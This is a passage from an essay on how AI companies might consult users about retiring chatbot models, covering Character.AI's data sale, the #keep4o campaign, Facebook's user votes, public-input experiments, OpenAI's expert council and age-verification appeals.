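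The judge approved the lead bidder the next day, after Character.AI disclosed that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors was behind it, according to Wall Street Journal coverage cited by Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. Smirks and Pangs then won the auction by bidding more than $32 million, over three times its opening offer. Disney separately won a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million.

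Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) announced the result on 2 December and denied that this was a sale to a data buyer. Adults' information would move with the platform so that they could keep using their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the accounts and data of under-18s would not move. The court will hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

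Leaving out minors' data meets one of the attorneys general's main demands, but it depends on Character.AI knowing who is a minor. The buyer would receive chats from a child who passed as an adult, and presumably also those of a user who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18. Character.AI has not said in the announcement whether it will delete the data it holds back, or whether teenagers can first download the old chats they could still read.

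For adults, the sale keeps their characters and histories together on a working service, which many companion users have asked for elsewhere. It also passes their most private conversations to a company they didn't choose. The Illinois Attorney General notes that the data for sale included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Any safeguard that records who is in trouble creates such sensitive data. A list of trusted contacts or a set of crisis instructions could also be sold if the company holding it failed.

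A fairer sale would let each adult decide whether to move. Those who refused would get a full copy of their chats before the chats were deleted. The court could ask for conditions like these, but the November contract ruled out any duties the buyer had not accepted.

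## Giving users a say: votes, panels, expert councils and appeals

Export and advance consent help users individually, but a company that retires a model does so for everyone. Users disagree about retirement, so a company that wants to consult them must first decide whom to ask.

### Who speaks for users

Wu counted 6,270 accounts under #keep4o, or about seven for every million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. Most of those users had no stake in GPT-4o, so a somewhat fairer comparison is with the people who chose the model. If between 114,000 and 800,000 people did so on an average day in January 2026, the accounts equal 0.8% to 5.5% of that number. They were still a small, self-selected group. The posts had 58 million views by the time Wu collected them, but views don't show how many people supported the campaign.

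A hashtag leaves out people who liked GPT-4o but never post on X, people who didn't mind moving to a newer model, and most of those whom the model may have harmed, along with their families. Some families went to court instead. Two weeks after GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI said that lawyers in the California proceeding planned to file new cases. Unlike a campaign on X, a court can make a company hand over documents. Campaigners and bereaved families were pressing OpenAI separately, and neither group had to answer the other.

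The campaign did try to collect better evidence. #Keep4o Community (2026), a case file sent to OpenAI in May, describes a survey of 645 people prepared for the justice departments of California and Delaware. Among users with disabilities, 65% called GPT-4o a significant or essential accessibility aid. Every respondent who had tried GPT-5.2 said it did not meet their accessibility needs. Such complete agreement suggests that this survey mainly reached supporters, like the one in the campaign's February press release. The disability finding still deserves checking, but only OpenAI could question a random sample of former GPT-4o users, because only it knows who they are.

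### What makes a loss acceptable

Whatever the company decides, some users will lose. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler used interviews with Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts to study how people judge decisions that go against them. How legitimate the residents considered the authorities depended more on being treated fairly than on getting what they wanted. They cared about having a chance to state their case and whether the official seemed neutral, respectful and sincerely concerned.

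The #keep4o posts fit Tyler's account fairly well. The most common theme Wu identified was OpenAI's response to users and whether they could trust the company (15.3% of posts), just ahead of experiences with the model (14.9%). Among the main reasons for keeping GPT-4o, users' rights most often appeared alone. On Tyler's account, jokes by OpenAI's staff about the model's funeral would have damaged the company's standing even among users who could have accepted the retirement.

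But people can see a process as fair when it isn't. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students rated a procedure as fairer when they could comment on a decision, even if it had already been made. A company could therefore gain goodwill by consulting users even if their comments have no effect on its policy.

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin proposed a test that depends less on feelings. They designed it for health insurers that refuse to pay for some treatments, and it has four conditions. The insurer must publish its decisions and the reasons for them. Fair-minded people must be able to accept those reasons as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources. Patients must be able to challenge a decision and get it revised in light of new evidence. Finally, someone must make sure the insurer meets the other three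 conditions.

Losing a chatbot is usually less serious than losing medical treatment, but the decisions are similar because a company with limited resources withdraws something a minority values highly. The table applies the test to GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026.

| Condition | What OpenAI did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Gave product reasons, but not the concerns about harm that officials reportedly discussed | Partly |
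| Relevant reasons | Cited low use, improved successors and a wish to focus on popular models | Mostly |
| Appeal | Named no way to contest the decision or the 15 days' notice | No |
| Enforcement | Left no outside body able to hold it to the promise of "plenty of notice" | No |

Even committed campaigners could accept that a little-used model takes resources to run. In their May case file, they proposed an extra subscription fee for GPT-4o, with a daily limit on use to control the cost. They mainly disputed OpenAI's factual claims, such as whether the newer models were adequate replacements, and an appeal would have let both sides test those claims. OpenAI might have had to say how many subscribers still chose GPT-4o and what it cost to run. According to the case file, the company had not responded to the campaign.

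OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025 worked as an appeal in practice, but only because the outcry was so large. A formal hearing for every retirement would be excessive, since few people campaigned for the several other models OpenAI retired on the same day as GPT-4o. A company could instead open a review only when enough users ask for one. Facebook once had a similar rule.

### Facebook's votes, 2009 to 2012

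In February 2009 Facebook withdrew new terms of service after 150,000 users joined a group against them, according to *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012), a notice from the American privacy organisation EPIC. Facebook (2009) then promised to let users comment on future policy changes and to hold a vote if enough of them commented. The result would bind the company only if more than 30% of active users took part. The scheme excluded decisions about the timing and rollout of products, so a similar one at OpenAI would probably not have covered GPT-4o's retirement.

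Facebook users voted three times. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009) and Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) reported on the first two votes, and *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) gave the audited result of the third.

| Vote | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | 60 million | 74.4% supported the new documents, and Facebook adopted them |
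| June 2012 | 342,632 | About 270 million | Not binding, and Facebook went ahead with its changes |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | More than 300 million | 589,141 (88%) wanted to keep the old documents, and Facebook replaced them |

Facebook's last user vote was partly about whether to abolish voting. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012), Elliot Schrage, a company vice-president, explained that Facebook now had more than a billion users, was publicly traded and answered to regulators around the world. He also said the voting scheme rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. Consumer Watchdog's *Give Us Comments, Not Votes, Says Facebook* reports that 7,000 comments could trigger a vote and that privacy activists had reached that threshold by copying and pasting.

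Facebook's complaint about copied comments was reasonable, but its turnout threshold made the votes almost meaningless. The final vote needed about 450 times as many participants as it got. *Effective Voice* (2020), a paper on how online communities govern themselves, separates *affective voice*, which expresses how people feel, from *effective voice*, which gives them a direct part in decisions. It suggests possible reasons for Facebook's poor turnout, including lack of awareness, the dullness of terms of service and dislike of both options. Users could reasonably conclude that an outcry worked better than the official procedure, since 150,000 protesters had won a reversal in 2009 and 589,141 voters failed to win one in 2012.

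Comments had a little more effect than votes. Schrage said the comments had led Facebook to clarify its proposals on privacy controls and on sharing data with its affiliates. But Facebook decided which comments to act on.

A lower threshold would give voters more power but make it easier for a small, organised group to win. Limiting the vote to people who use the feature would help with turnout, but GPT-4o's remaining users would almost certainly have voted to keep it. Other customers would have shared the cost, and families who blamed the model for a death would have had no vote. A vote among users is better suited to choices that mainly affect the voters, such as between a longer wind-down and a better export tool.

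### Public-input experiments and random panels

A company can invite a sample of people chosen to resemble the population instead of waiting for people to come forward. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a constitution, a written set of principles for the model's behaviour. In 2023, it asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which values AI should reflect, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). The organisers turned the answers into 75 principles and compared them with Anthropic's existing 58.

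In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment, in which they also trained a model on the public's constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) concludes that this model performed as well as or better than the one trained on Anthropic's principles. It also describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Anthropic kept its own constitution, but in 2024 it added a principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

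In 2023 OpenAI awarded ten grants to outside projects on "democratic inputs to AI", and in January 2024 it announced a team to continue the work, according to Silicon Republic. The team published its first results on 27 August 2025, less than three weeks after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible replies to each and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec. The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time, and disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

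Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, reports that OpenAI clarified its rules on political content for broad audiences but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular groups. Less than seven weeks later, however, Sam Altman promised to allow erotica for verified adults.

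OpenAI acknowledged the method's weaknesses. It had chosen the prompts, required participants to read English, and never shown them the final proposals. Participants had also judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance, which were later the two main issues in the dispute over adult mode. In 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in this kind of public input.

*Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that the public set the objectives and experts write the detailed rules for meeting them. A test on conversations about mental health found objectives that about 96% of Americans supported. That level of agreement is encouraging, but it may be easier to reach on a broad aim, such as keeping people safe, than on a specific safeguard. Campaigners and OpenAI could both endorse that aim and still disagree about whether affection for a chatbot should trigger safety routing.

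A *citizens' assembly* gives a randomly selected group time to hear evidence, question witnesses and discuss an issue before making recommendations. Ireland convened one with 99 citizens before its 2018 referendum on abortion. A company could ask a similar panel whether to retire a model and on what terms, and let campaigners, clinicians and bereaved families give evidence.

A purely random panel would include very few of the people most affected. If 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o each day, a panel of 1,000 users would contain about one of them, along with one or two people who showed the signs of heightened attachment that OpenAI measured. The other members might have little sympathy for AI companionship. In a survey of 51,993 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that therapy and reducing loneliness were among the lowest-ranked hopes for AI, while 56% of respondents worried that AI would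 leave people unable to think for themselves.

The organisers could reserve places for GPT-4o users, drawn at random from account records so that campaign leaders could not choose them, and for people who had reported harm. The number of reserved places, the choice of witnesses and the wording of the question all greatly influence the result, which is a good reason for an outside body to run the panel. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of people trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts. The panel would also need some power, or at least a promise from the company to publish a reply to each recommendation.

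### OpenAI's expert council

OpenAI has relied more on specialists. The eight original members of its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI came from fields such as psychology, psychiatry, public health and human-computer interaction. A stored version of the announcement, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), lists only six, including David Mohr, who studies digital treatments for depression and anxiety, and Munmun De Choudhury, who uses computational methods to study mental health. It omits Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski. The article *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* pointed out that the original council had no suicide prevention expert, a serious gap for a company facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

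The council's job is to advise OpenAI, ask it questions and help define healthy interaction with AI. Before the council formally existed, some members helped decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. OpenAI also worked with the council on Trusted Contact. Specialists can improve a safeguard in ways a petition can't, because they know, for example, how a frightened parent might read an alert.

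The council's advice doesn't bind OpenAI. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," the company wrote when it announced the council. Members unanimously warned OpenAI about adult mode, but the company did not stop the project at the time, and the public learned of the warning from a newspaper. In the announcement, OpenAI did not commit to publishing the council's advice or explaining why it had rejected any of it.

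OpenAI chooses the members of its expert council and sets much of the agenda, so it could gradually favour advisers who agree with it. The members' objection to adult mode shows that this had not happened by January 2026. Letting the council publish its advice without the company's permission would be a simple protection. Fixed terms would also help, because OpenAI could not then quietly drop a critic.

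The council is made up of experts, and its published membership includes nobody chosen to speak for people with AI companions or for families who have lost someone. Adding one or two such people would bring in experience that the specialists may lack, but neither a single campaigner nor a hashtag could speak for all GPT-4o users.

### The #keep4o submission to the United Nations

In 2026 some campaigners looked beyond the company and sent a written submission to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a supporter's post on a Google developer forum, they raised the abrupt retirement of models and its effects on users' trust and access. They also argued, according to the post, that AI policy undervalues first-hand experience because it favours people with institutional backing, technical credentials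 and political connections.

That is a fair criticism of expert councils, and the UN process did let users without credentials put their case on the record. But they competed with many others for attention. The automatic transcript of the opening session, the UN's *Setting the Scene*, is garbled but appears to mention 1,600 written contributions. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

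The submission had almost no power over OpenAI. According to a UN transcript, the two chairs used the discussions to write a summary. Neither the summary nor the meeting could order a company to restore a model. Inviting written submissions also favours groups with the time and staff to write them, including the companies. The submission may still help campaigners persuade a government to take up notice periods or access for disabled users, perhaps before the next dialogue in New York in May 2027.

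The forum post used the submission to argue that Google should keep Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone replied that the official feedback form was a more direct way to reach the people deciding this. That was sensible advice, but a feedback form doesn't entitle users to an answer.

### Appeals by adults classed as minors

ChatGPT users have a working appeal against one kind of decision. An adult misclassified as a teenager can leave the teenage version by verifying their age through Persona. This can overturn the decision because users can prove their own age, and the correction does not disadvantage other users.

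The age check doesn't work equally well for everyone. Some adults have no suitable ID, look young or refuse to give a company their documents, and a teenager might pass by using an older brother's face. Even a small error rate would matter at ChatGPT's size. If the system wrongly restricted 21 million adults, as in the earlier hypothetical, and Persona then failed to recognise 1% of them as adults, 210,000 people would need another way to prove their age.

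European data protection law may entitle some users to human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, they can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. It is debatable whether losing the adult version of a chatbot is significant enough. An adult who is refused a violent story probably has a weak case, while someone who loses a companion chatbot they have relied on for years has a stronger one.

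Users also can't use the age appeal to challenge the rule itself. It doesn't help someone correctly identified as 17 who thinks the teenage version is too restrictive, and a verified adult may still get safety routing.

OpenAI could extend the idea to routing by letting people whose messages it often reroutes ask for a review. Trained staff, like those who already check Trusted Contact alerts, could read a few of the rerouted conversations and make the system less sensitive for that account if it had been rerouting messages unnecessarily. The user would have to let a stranger read very private messages, and the reviewer might miss a real danger. But a person who loses their chosen model every time they mention their late father could at least report the problem to a human.
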